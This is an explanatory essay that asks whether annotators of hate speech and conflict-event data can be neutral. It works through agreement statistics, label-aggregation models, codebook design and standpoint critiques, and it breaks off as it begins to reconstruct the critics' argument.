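# Can human annotators be neutral when labelling political violence and hate speech?

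## Labels, ground truth and what it would mean for an annotator to be neutral

Hate speech classifiers are programs that sort posts into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Social media companies use them to moderate content, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates and whom it targets. Scholars of war do similar sorting when they turn news reports and testimony into event datasets, tables in which each row records a battle, a bombing or a killing with its date, place, type and actors. Both kinds of work depend on people who assign labels, called annotators or, in conflict research, coders. The labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a classifier are called the ground truth.

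Whether annotators can be neutral depends a good deal on what "neutral" means, and also on what happens to a label after they assign it.

### From a disputed post to a training set

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) reprints a tweet from 2020, with its wording slightly changed so that nobody can trace the writer: "#DISGUSTING #Democrats terrorize old folks just before #elections2020". The paper also documents the steps that turned such tweets into data.

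The researchers gathered English tweets with hashtags or keywords about Covid-19, the US presidential election or Black Lives Matter, and drew 400,000 at random. Because most tweets are easy cases, they ran five classifiers on these and selected equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, nearly unanimous and split. The classifiers therefore influenced which tweets the annotators saw.

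The annotators then applied a codebook, a set of written definitions and decision rules, with two labels: offensive and not offensive. "Offensive" is broader than "hateful", because a swear word can offend without attacking anyone for their race or religion. Five native speakers from the United States judged each tweet through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To catch people who clicked at random, the team hid one check tweet, which three linguists had labelled unanimously, in every batch of five. It discarded any batch in which the annotator mislabelled the check tweet, and all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent of the check tweets right.

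Three of the five annotators called the tweet about Democrats offensive and two did not. Majority vote reduced their answers to a single label, "offensive", a step known as aggregation. Another tweet, "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", went 3–2 the other way and was labelled "not offensive". Either label would have flipped if one annotator had changed their mind, and a different panel would also flip such labels fairly often. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, a random panel of five will still return a majority for "not offensive" about 32 per cent of the time.

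Finally, the team put 75 per cent of the tweets into a training set and 25 per cent into a test set. A classifier learns from the labels in the training set and is scored against those in the test set. If the Democrats tweet is in the test set, labelling it "not offensive", as two of the five annotators did, counts as an error. One of the team's classifiers had an F1 score of 0.86 on test tweets where the annotators were unanimous and 0.57 where they split 3–2. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed posts against false alarms. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the classifier and how much to the labels.

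Majority vote is the usual way to settle on a label when annotators disagree. For *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, Binny Mathew and colleagues had three annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and took the majority label. They dropped the 919 posts on which all three chose different labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) tabulates 22 public datasets, of which 12 use majority vote and only one keeps the annotators' individual labels.

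The standard training formula expects one right answer per example, but Sirotkina (2026) points out in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that a programmer can replace that answer with the shares of the vote (0.6 and 0.4 for our tweet) by changing one line of code. Annotation platforms were designed around single labels, and most projects kept the habit. Sirotkina argues that a single label favours whichever group is most numerous among the annotators. This is true for posts on which the groups differ, but it matters much less for the many posts on which everybody agrees.

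### From a news report to a row in a table

Suppose a local newspaper reports that gunmen killed four people at a market. The army blames a rebel group, and the group denies it.

The organisation Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED, 2023) codes such reports from sources in more than 75 languages. An ACLED researcher would first decide whether the killing meets the criteria for inclusion. Those criteria differ between datasets and affect the count before any coder starts work. The researcher would then fill in the date, the location, the type of event and the actors. The difficult entry is the attacker, who could be recorded as the rebel group or as unidentified gunmen.

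ACLED researchers label events using a global methodology and country-specific rules, and they discuss doubtful cases with colleagues and managers rather than putting them to a panel vote. Each week's data then go through three rounds of review. According to ACLED, the researcher checks their own consistency, a regional manager checks consistency between researchers, and a global team checks consistency between regions. This surely makes the data more consistent. But the people who end up agreeing have discussed the case and answer to the same managers, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a label than the same verdict from strangers working separately.

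The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose work has been used by truth commissions and international tribunals, describes a more formal check in *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)*. The group gives several coders the same source document, such as a witness's testimony, and compares what they extract. It expects some differences, which it attributes to how each coder interprets the document and how carefully they work. A measure of agreement doesn't show which of these caused a difference.

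### What agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label, usually with a correction for luck. Take two annotators, A and B, who label the same 100 posts:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 20 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them says "hateful" 30 times in 100, and two people who did that blindly would agree fairly often. They would both say "hateful" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both say "not hateful" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators fill:

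κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, so A and B fall short. These thresholds are conventions, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these metrics, warns that scores from different metrics are not always comparable and can be interpreted only in relation to the task.

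Cohen's kappa is limited to two annotators, but Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number. Alpha also allows for missing labels and can treat "slightly hateful" and "very hateful" as closer together than either is to "not hateful". It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when a label is rare. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), American annotators labelled posts about the 2024 US election. They agreed on hate speech 91 per cent of the time, yet average kappa was 0.32 and alpha 0.18. For example, if two annotators each mark five posts out of 100 as hateful and have only one of those posts in common, they agree on 92 posts, 91 of which neither marked as hateful. Their kappa is 0.16.

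Even a perfect kappa would not show that the labels are right. Kappa is calculated only from the annotators' own labels, so it cannot detect a mistake they share. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) says of annotation in general that a team can be perfectly reliable while all its members hold the same bias or misconception. For example, two annotators who don't know a coded slur will agree that posts containing it are harmless. Similarly, if two coders both rely on the army's press release, they will name the same attacker at the market even if the release is false.

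### Error, bias and reasonable disagreement

When annotators disagree, the reason matters. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, some workers made careless errors by ticking "true" for everything or "false" for everything. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. Annotators will usually withdraw such a label if they are shown the item again.

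Systematic bias remains when a coder rechecks their own labels, because someone who habitually believes one government's casualty figures and doubts its enemy's will do so again. In a reasonable disagreement, by contrast, two careful people have the same facts and instructions, but the wording allows both of their answers. For example, they might disagree about whether calling a politician's supporters a cult is offensive or ordinary political abuse.

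*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows an equation from psychological testing, in which an observed label is the item's true value plus three other terms: the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. Repeated labelling helps to separate these terms. If the same annotator labels the same post differently on Monday and Friday, the difference reflects passing conditions, and if two annotators differ in the same way every time, it reflects their stable tendencies.

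But a stable difference between annotators counts as error only if the post has one true label. Chew and colleagues also give a version of the model in which each annotator may have their own true label, so some of that difference counts as legitimate variation. They offer a statistical check of which version fits a dataset better, and demonstrate it on a task where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the dispute over hate speech labels arises because people have different versions in mind.

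Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found at least one dissenting label on 48.7 per cent of the posts in HateXplain's training set. That dataset also records which words each annotator highlighted as the reason for a label. On posts where the annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs who had chosen different labels. In 58 per cent of those pairs, the words both annotators had highlighted made up more than half of the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed, which people who had skimmed the post would rarely do. But Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with only three annotators per post, nobody can tell a settled difference in threshold from one person's misreading.

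Leonardelli and colleagues took the tweets on which their annotators had split 3–2, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained a classifier on the result. Its score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The split votes therefore carried information, which rules out pure carelessness as their explanation. Bias and reasonable disagreement both remain possible, since both are systematic.

Some labels look like plain mistakes. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reread the 597 HateXplain test posts on which their own model had contradicted the official label, and judged 335 of those labels problematic. Some of these posts insulted people for their identity but had the label "normal". The researchers' judgments are annotations too, and they reread only posts where a wrong label would favour their model. The 335 is therefore not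 an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

### Four things people mean by "neutral"

Calling labels biased assumes a neutral point from which they deviate, and people use "neutral" in at least four senses. It can describe an annotator with no stake in the matter, who belongs to neither army, neither party, and neither the group that a post attacks nor the group it comes from. It can describe labels that do not vary with the annotator's identity, so that replacing a Muslim annotator with a Hindu one, or a Republican with a Democrat, would not change them. It can also mean that the annotator applies the same rule to every side, or that the rule rests on a definition that favours no side.

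An annotator can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A student coding a civil war on another continent may have no stake in it, but if she has read only newspapers that call one side's actions "operations" and the other's "attacks", she may make the same distinction in her coding. A man whose brother died fighting in that war has a strong stake in it, yet he applies one rule to every side if he codes killings by his brother's unit exactly as he codes killings by the enemy. A supervisor could check both annotators by swapping the names of the armies in the reports and seeing whether the codes change.

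Labels can be unfair even when they do not vary with the annotator's identity. Suppose annotators of every party and religion look down on Roma people, and leave unflagged insults against them that they would flag against anyone else. Comparing Christian with Muslim annotators, or left-wing with right-wing annotators, would show no difference.

A label also depends on the definition, so it can change even when the annotator doesn't. If a codebook reserves the word "terrorism" for groups outside the state, even a scrupulous coder will never record a government's bombing of a market as terrorism. The same is true of hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave some of their annotators a two-part test: the post must be abusive, and it must target a protected group or its members for belonging to it. Wang and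 colleagues' definition also includes false statements that damage a person's reputation. The tweet about Democrats doesn't meet the first definition unless supporters of a party are a protected group, but it could well meet the second.

It is not obvious how a definition can favour no side. A definition that names no side may still apply mostly to one of them, because the two sides fight or talk differently. For example, a rule about car bombs will count more against a force that has no aircraft. Some people would call that rule neutral because its wording is neutral, while others would judge it by its effects, and no labelling experiment can settle which of them is right.

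### What annotators are asked to do, and what they bring

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instructions for annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one stated rule and set their own views aside. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement, and the researchers expect them to differ. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a scholar studying how opinions about hate vary needs descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues argue that projects that choose neither approach produce data that serve neither purpose.

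The paper tests the contrast on 200 tweets that had split annotators in an earlier project two to one. It randomly assigned 60 British annotators to three groups of 20. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines available. The third answered the same question about criteria but had only the two-part definition.

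| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa (version for many annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators who had the short definition disagreed as much as those giving their own opinions, and about much the same posts. Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement on tweets chosen because they were contentious. So annotators can put their own views aside to a considerable degree if they have detailed instructions, though whether those instructions are fair depends on the people who wrote them.

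A neutral annotator would have to set aside their positionality, which is the way their social position, history and commitments shape what they notice and how they judge it. Everyone has a positionality, including people who have never had reason to think about it. Lived experience is a narrower term for first-hand experience of what is being judged, such as having been a target of hate or having lived through a war. It can give an annotator useful knowledge, as when a survivor recognises a militia from the way it runs a checkpoint, and at the same time give them a personal stake in the judgement.

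Projects mostly record annotators' positionality with a demographic form at recruitment, but these forms are imprecise. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 ambiguous posts, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable", which a migrant and a lifelong resident might interpret differently. For the posts about religion, they recruited 12 native-born people who were either Christian or non-religious and whose forms suggested no relevant experience. Five of them then reported direct personal experience of the topic.

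Researchers have drawn four broad conclusions about neutrality in labelling. Some hold that clear rules, training and statistical correction can make labels neutral enough for the ways they are used. Others reply that every label reflects the annotator's social position, even when it seems neutral. Perspectivists hold that on evaluative tasks such as hate speech, differing labels should be kept as data rather than removed as errors. And some maintain that certain labels are wrong whoever gives them, because what a post says or who fired on a market doesn't depend on annotators' votes or points of view.

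## The view that rules, training and statistics can make labels neutral enough

People who hold this view accept that annotators have opinions, but they treat neutrality as a property of the procedure and think a good procedure can still produce impartial labels. Similarly, a doctor who wants a drug to work can run a fair trial of it if the drug is assigned at random and she doesn't know which patients received it.

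Suppose that one coder sympathises with the army and another with the rebels, and that their codebook lets them name an attacker only when a source outside the conflict has done so. Only the army has accused the rebels of the market killing, so both coders should enter "unidentified gunmen", whatever they believe. Their sympathies then make no difference to the dataset, and there is no need to find coders without a stake in the war. The labels are neutral in two senses, because the same rule applies to every side and a different coder would give the same labels.

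How neutral labels need to be depends on their use. A researcher who wants to know whether abuse of a minority doubled during an election can tolerate many wrong labels, as long as the errors stay about the same from month to month. A company that suspends accounts based on its labels can tolerate far fewer errors.

### From a codebook to a final label

The usual first step is to replace a broad question with narrower ones that annotators can answer by pointing at something in the text. Asking whether a post compares members of a religious group to animals, for example, leaves much less room for opinion than asking whether it is hateful. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana et al., 2022) proposes that a definition should settle five matters: which groups count as targets, whether a group's social status matters, who is speaking, what kind of negative reference the post makes, and what consequences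 it might have. A conflict codebook can similarly replace "Was this a massacre?" with questions about how many people died, whether they were armed, and whom the sources name as the killers.

The team then tests the draft guidelines on a sample, because readers find ambiguities that the writers missed. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) ran pilot rounds on 4,668 tweets. Many annotators marked pornography as hateful, and some did not highlight both the abusive words and the group under attack. The researchers changed the guidelines before collecting the 4,999 tweets they meant to analyse.

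In training, coders label practice items and compare their answers with worked ones to find their mistakes. A qualification test then keeps out people who can't or won't apply the rules, as the hidden check tweets of Leonardelli and colleagues did. But such a test measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. If the key comes from one side of a dispute, the test will select coders who share that side's view.

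In double coding, two people label the same item without consulting each other. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group does this with testimony, and HRDAG values it partly because agreement helps to defend an analysis: it is evidence that the coders applied the criteria consistently. That matters to a group whose work may end up before a tribunal. A lawyer who accuses one coder of favouring the victims has to explain why a second coder, working alone, extracted the same facts. (If both coders favour the victims, the lawyer still has a point.)

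Double coding is expensive, so many projects do it only for a sample. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) describe the common routine, in which two or more annotators label a sample, the team revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough, and then one annotator labels each remaining item. They point out that surprisingly few people ask whether the sample resembles the rest of the data.

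When coders disagree, an adjudicator has to settle the label. Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement in prescriptive annotation calls for action, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Suppose that two coders name different attackers because the codebook doesn't mention accusations by a party to the fighting. The adjudicator's own sympathies might influence her if she just picks the more plausible attacker. It is better if she writes a rule about such accusations, applies it to every party, and sends earlier events back for recoding.

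*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that most projects lose. The paper concerns annotation in general, but these records would be especially useful for contested subjects, because a supervisor could check whether coders invoke a rule against one army more readily than against the other in similar cases. A team can also hide the names of political actors from annotators.

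Coders working on a dataset that covers many countries must also be consistent with one another. One researcher might code a village raid as violence against civilians while a colleague covering a neighbouring country codes a very similar raid as a battle. Regional and global reviewers at ACLED look for such differences, and an internal quality assurance team also regularly checks the data. These checks do not establish that the shared rules are the right ones, and two careful projects with different rules can report different totals for the same war.

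The best evidence for the procedural view is Röttger and colleagues' experiment, in which detailed guidelines sharply increased agreement. Rahman and colleagues' procedure was less successful. Their annotators first looked for language that was derogatory or incited violence, then identified the group it targeted, and highlighted words to justify their answers before judging whether the tweet was hateful. The final judgement matched the annotator's own earlier answers 94.5 per cent of the time, but annotators agreed with one another only 72 per cent of the time, and kappa was 0.16. Kappa was low partly because hateful tweets were rare. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is less sensitive to rarity, was 0.58.

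Rahman and colleagues regard the self-consistency as important evidence of quality. It shows that the annotators followed the structure of the definition, but they presumably still disagreed about whether a particular phrase was derogatory. If so, splitting up the question moved the disagreement to a smaller question without removing it.

### Whether a precise codebook makes backgrounds matter less

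Bhandari concludes that a project that leaves the meaning of hate partly to its annotators benefits from hiring people with an insider's perspective, such as members of the targeted group. If a precise codebook has already minimised subjectivity, Bhandari considers it acceptable to hire people who don't share the victims' experiences.

On this view, an annotator's history can influence a label only where the rules leave a choice. That seems right for judgements about where to draw a line, but less convincing for perception, because a rule against coded slurs doesn't help an annotator who doesn't recognise one.

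An experiment on media bias offers some support for this view. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles using randomly assigned definitions of bias. Ratings of "linguistic bias" on a six-point scale averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For "political bias", the largest gap between definitions was only 0.19. Explaining the same definition at greater length usually made no difference. Annotators' political orientation had effects smaller than 0.10 of a point, so the choice of definition generally affected the average rating more than annotators' politics did.

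But the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals saw more bias in conservative articles and conservatives saw more in liberal ones, the two tendencies could cancel out in the average and leave almost no overall effect of politics. Annotators who had the same definition also disagreed substantially about the same article, with an alpha of 0.39. Wessel and colleagues therefore treat their results as shifts in the distribution of ratings, and warn against assuming that any one definition gives an article a stable label.

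A precise codebook also shifts the contested choices from the annotators to its author. Bhandari sketches a definition for a dataset on hate against sexual minorities: a post must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and must insult the minority or incite violence, hatred or discrimination against it. Under this definition, annotators would not label an attack on heterosexual people as hate, however vicious it was. That is reasonable for a study of minorities, but showing that annotators applied the definition consistently would not answer someone who objected to the exclusion.

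Röttger and colleagues reply that a written rule is at least visible. Outsiders can read it, challenge it and decide not to use data labelled under it, which they can't do with the private standards of several hundred annotators. This is an advantage, but no codebook can cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and annotators must use their own judgement wherever such guidelines have a gap.

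### Estimating each annotator's errors

Even after training, some annotators will flag too much and others will miss too much, and majority vote gives them all equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a correction for a similar problem in medicine, where several doctors take a history from the same patient and record different answers. The method can estimate how often each doctor errs, and in which direction, even when the true answers are unknown.

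Applied to hate speech, the model has two kinds of unknown. One is the share of posts that are truly hateful. The others are two rates for each annotator: how often they catch a hateful post and how often they clear a post that isn't hateful. Suppose that 20 per cent of posts are hateful, and that three annotators label one post as follows:

| Annotator | Catches hateful posts | Clears other posts | Label for this post |
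|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | hateful |
| B | 90% | 60% | hateful |
| C | 60% | 95% | not hateful |

If the post is hateful, A and B each had a 0.90 chance of flagging it and C had a 0.40 chance of missing it. If it isn't, A and B each had a 0.40 chance of flagging it by mistake and C had a 0.95 chance of clearing it. Multiplying these by the share of each kind of post gives:

hateful: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.0648

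not hateful: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.1216

The probability that the post is hateful is 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.1216), or 35 per cent, although the majority called it hateful. Two flags from A and B are weak evidence because they often flag harmless posts, and harmless posts are much more common than hateful ones. If C had also flagged the post, the probability would have been 94 per cent.

In practice nobody knows these rates at the start. The computer can begin by treating the majority labels as true and counting each annotator's errors against them. It uses those error rates to calculate a probability for every post, as above, then recounts the errors with these probabilities as weights. It repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. This can work because three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns are just enough to determine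 the seven unknowns.

However, a mirror-image solution fits the votes equally well, one in which the posts we would call harmless are the hateful ones and the annotators are usually wrong. Only the assumption that most annotators do better than chance rules it out. Passonneau and Carpenter therefore warn that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial.

The model does handle a few bad annotators well. Someone who calls 90 per cent of posts hateful regardless of their content has no influence on the result. An annotator who over-flags predictably still contributes information, because the model can discount their flags and give more weight to their decisions to clear a post. This illustrates the procedural view that a biased person can improve the final label if we know the bias.

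*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, and some did worse than chance. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's model recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, compared with 79.4 per cent for majority vote. Weighting the votes by each annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority vote, because a single weight cannot distinguish people who over-flag from people who miss too much. In a different simulation, without the annotators who did worse than chance, the model's advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

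Those simulated items had true labels because a programmer assigned them. The simulations also drew each annotator's errors independently, as the model requires, but real annotators may make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B learned what hate speech is from the same source, and their false positives always fall on the same posts. Their individual error rates haven't changed, but they now agree on 96 per cent of posts, and the model can fit that much agreement only by treating both as highly accurate. It would estimate that about half of all posts are hateful, when the real figure is 20 per cent, and that C misses most of the hateful ones.

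So the correction can make the labels worse when annotators share a bias, and it makes C look careless even though C was right about most of the disputed posts. Two coders who trust the army's press office would have the same effect on a conflict dataset. Such shared standards are quite likely in practice, since *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that annotators from different demographic groups used different criteria in the same task.

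### Placing comments and annotators on one scale

Dawid and Skene's model treats a post as either hateful or not, whereas Rasch models, which come from psychological and educational testing, use a continuous scale. The best-known application to hate speech is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). For this corpus, 11,143 American workers recruited on Mechanical Turk rated about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

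The researchers first sketched a spectrum with eight levels: support for genocide, violence, dehumanisation, hostility, bias, neutral references to a group, counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) and supportive speech. They then asked annotators ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised anyone or called for violence, rather than asking them to place it on the spectrum. The last question was whether the comment was hate speech. The researchers also underlined known slurs and added a pop-up note naming the group each might refer to, so that ignorance of a slur would affect the ratings less.

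The model turns the answers into a score for each comment. It predicts the odds that an annotator will choose answer *k* over the next milder answer:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's position on the scale, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the annotator's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer *k*. Few comments get a "yes" on genocide, so that question has a high difficulty (3.11), while the sentiment question has a low one (−2.62). As in exam marking, a severe annotator is reluctant to give high ratings, which here means being reluctant to rate comments as hateful.

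One comment in the corpus reads "They are arabs. Do you need any other explanations?" and has a score of 0.90. The yes-or-no question about hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86 and needs no τ. For an annotator with zero severity, the log-odds of "yes" are 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04, a probability of 51 per cent. With a severity of 1 the probability falls to 28 per cent, and with −1 it rises to 74 per cent.

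Annotators can therefore give different answers and all behave as the model predicts. This is why Kennedy and colleagues don't require high agreement, which most projects treat as the main sign of quality. They want each annotator to be consistent, so that the model can sum up that person's style in a single number and subtract it. The comment's score should then not depend on which annotators saw it.

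Estimating an annotator's severity requires distinguishing someone who is reluctant to rate comments as hateful from someone who happened to see mild ones. The researchers therefore gave each annotator 20 ordinary comments, spread across the expected range of hatefulness, and six from a common reference set of 80. About four people rated each ordinary comment, while each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. These overlaps linked all the annotators into one network, so the model could compare even people who had no comment in common. The severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, which means that very little of the variation between annotators was noise.

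The scores also gave Kennedy and colleagues reason to doubt parts of their own scheme. Reference comments for hostility and dehumanisation had similar average scores, as did those for violence and genocide, and the researchers considered merging each pair. An early version of the paper placed counterspeech further from hate than supportive speech. But its supportive comment scored −2.99, which is further from hate than the −0.82 for its example of counterspeech, and the later version reverses the order.

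Conflict researchers could use either model in principle, but both need several independent labels for each event. A system like ACLED's, in which one researcher codes an event and others review it, doesn't produce them.

### One scale and one severity

The model measures each annotator's severity only relative to the others, so it cannot correct a prejudice that they all share. If every annotator considers insults to Roma people mild, those insults will receive low scores.

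A further assumption is that all annotators use the same scale, even if they draw the line at different points on it. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, used a model that lets the data determine the number of scales. Ten annotators judged the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration, and the number they called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. Differences in severity alone could produce that range, but the analysis divided the annotators into a group of six and a group of four, each with its own scale of racism. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60. The groups mostly agreed about crude insults and stereotypes but disagreed about political commentary on the news, which one group often saw as racism and the other as opinion.

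This is decent evidence against a single scale, but not a fair test of the whole procedure. The annotators had minimal training and nobody adjudicated their disagreements, so a defender could say that with a codebook they would have known how to treat political commentary. The model also assigns each person entirely to one scale, which may make the division look cleaner than it is. But the ten annotators had similar social backgrounds, and a more varied group might well have needed more scales.

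Relying on a single-scale model can also lead researchers to discard evidence against it. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove annotators whose ratings seemed poor. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click at random, but someone with a coherent and unusual idea of hate speech will also fit the model badly, and the statistics may not distinguish the two.

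The most serious difficulty for a claim of neutrality is that the model can miss annotators who are strict about attacks on one group only. Suppose an annotator has a severity of −1 for comments about Christians and +1 for comments about Muslims. If the comments are equally hateful and an average annotator would flag half of them, this annotator would flag 73 per cent of those about Christians and 27 per cent of those about Muslims. If the two kinds are equally common, the estimated severity will be close to zero, so the model will treat the annotator as average and correct nothing. The same would happen with a coder who readily records rebel killings as attacks on civilians but hesitates over killings by the army.

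Defenders have a good answer to this, which is to estimate the leaning as well. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, add a term for each combination of annotator and target group:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ + β

The annotator in the example would have a β of about +1 for comments about Christians and −1 for comments about Muslims, and the model could then adjust for both. Sachdeva and colleagues used such terms to look for race-linked leanings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) later found that these leanings were real but small.

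*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) extends Dawid and Skene's model in a similar way, letting each annotator's error rates depend on a group attribute as well as on the true label. It also enforces demographic parity, which generally requires the share of positive labels to be about the same for every group. That would be a strange requirement for hate speech if some groups really do receive more of it.

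Estimating these extra terms takes a lot of data. An annotator who rates 26 comments may see only a handful about any one group, and for most annotators Sachdeva and colleagues could not distinguish β from zero. Some of these annotators surely had no leaning, and others probably rated too few comments to reveal one. The researchers also tried pooling people by identity, with one term for, say, all Black annotators rating comments about white people. Pooling gives more stable estimates but assumes that everyone in a category has the same leaning. A leaning that all annotators share would still go undetected, because it would change the scores of the comments themselves.

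Even a precise estimate of β doesn't show that the annotator is mistaken. Somebody who flags more comments about Muslims than other people may be oversensitive, or may understand insinuations that the others miss. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for this reason, and regard some of these sensitivities as desirable. A project that subtracts β assumes that the average annotator is right about attacks on Muslims.

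A defender of procedure would try to settle that question by revising the codebook. The team could collect the comments that the annotator and the others labelled differently, ask each of them what they took the words to mean, and write a rule that applies to comparable remarks about any religion. This should work well when the annotator knew something the others didn't. But if they all understood the remark and still disagreed about whether it was hateful, whoever writes the codebook has to choose between their views.

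## The view that every label reflects the annotator's social position

Defenders of procedure want codebook authors to choose carefully and publish their choices, but other scholars, many influenced by feminist philosophy of science, think that having to choose at all rules out neutrality. A codebook's author has a history and commitments, so an annotator who sets her own views aside to follow the rules adopts the author's views instead. In these scholars' view, labels look neutral when everyone who made and checked them shares a standpoint.

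### Seeing from somewhere

The phrase that critics of neutrality quote most often is the "god trick", which the American historian of science Donna Haraway uses in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. In her examples, a dog sees few colours but has a huge brain area for smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a space probe sends back signals that engineers turn into colour pictures. Each way of sensing picks up something real and misses a great deal, and none is the standard from which the others deviate. Haraway thinks human knowledge works the same way. If a researcher admits where she is looking from, other people can hold her to account for what she missed. Haraway wants to keep the word "objectivity" for limited views of this kind.

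In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) grants that scientific method is fairly good at removing values that differ between researchers, because those differences stand out when other people repeat the work. But she argues that the method has no procedure for noticing values that all the researchers share. Harding was writing about biology and social science, but the same limitation applies to Dawid and Skene's model and the Rasch models, which cannot detect values that all the annotators share.

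Harding calls her remedy "strong objectivity". She argues that researchers should study themselves and their own community as critically as they study their subject. They should also start from the lives of marginalised people, since those who benefit from a social order seldom have reason to question it. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did most of the work of looking after children, the sick and the house. This freed men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the men came to see what the women did as natural rather than as labour. Somebody who starts from the women's lives will ask why the work is divided this way. Harding adds that although researchers should take their questions from marginal lives, the answers may lie with the people at the centre who make policy.

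For an annotation project, this would mean asking Roma people what a draft codebook overlooks before anyone labels a post, but not necessarily letting them decide every label.

Harding goes further in a later article, *Strong objectivity* (1995), describing neutrality as an obstacle to objectivity when distorting values have already shaped a project. If a coder doubts a one-sided definition of terrorism but applies it without complaint because she wants to be neutral, she helps bring the distortion into the dataset.

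Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021), in *Disembodied Machine Learning*, apply Haraway's critique to programs that process language. They argue that a system's designers, its data and the trained model all reflect social positions. In one of their examples, a well-known dataset of offensive tweets, nearly every tweet containing the n-word is labelled abusive, which they attribute to a white idea of respectability. African-American communities have given the word many other meanings, and an annotator who doesn't know them will mistake friendly talk for abuse. Waseem and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that seem purely technical, pointing out that the standard list of English word classes comes from a linguistic theory that suits some varieties of English better than others.

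They conclude that removing bias is close to impossible and that the available methods correct only a fraction of it. The n-word example doesn't establish such a strong conclusion, because people noticed the error, could explain it, and could reduce it in the next dataset with a better rule and annotators who know the dialect.

### The argument in steps

People who hold this view rarely set out their premises one by one. A fair reconstruction is:

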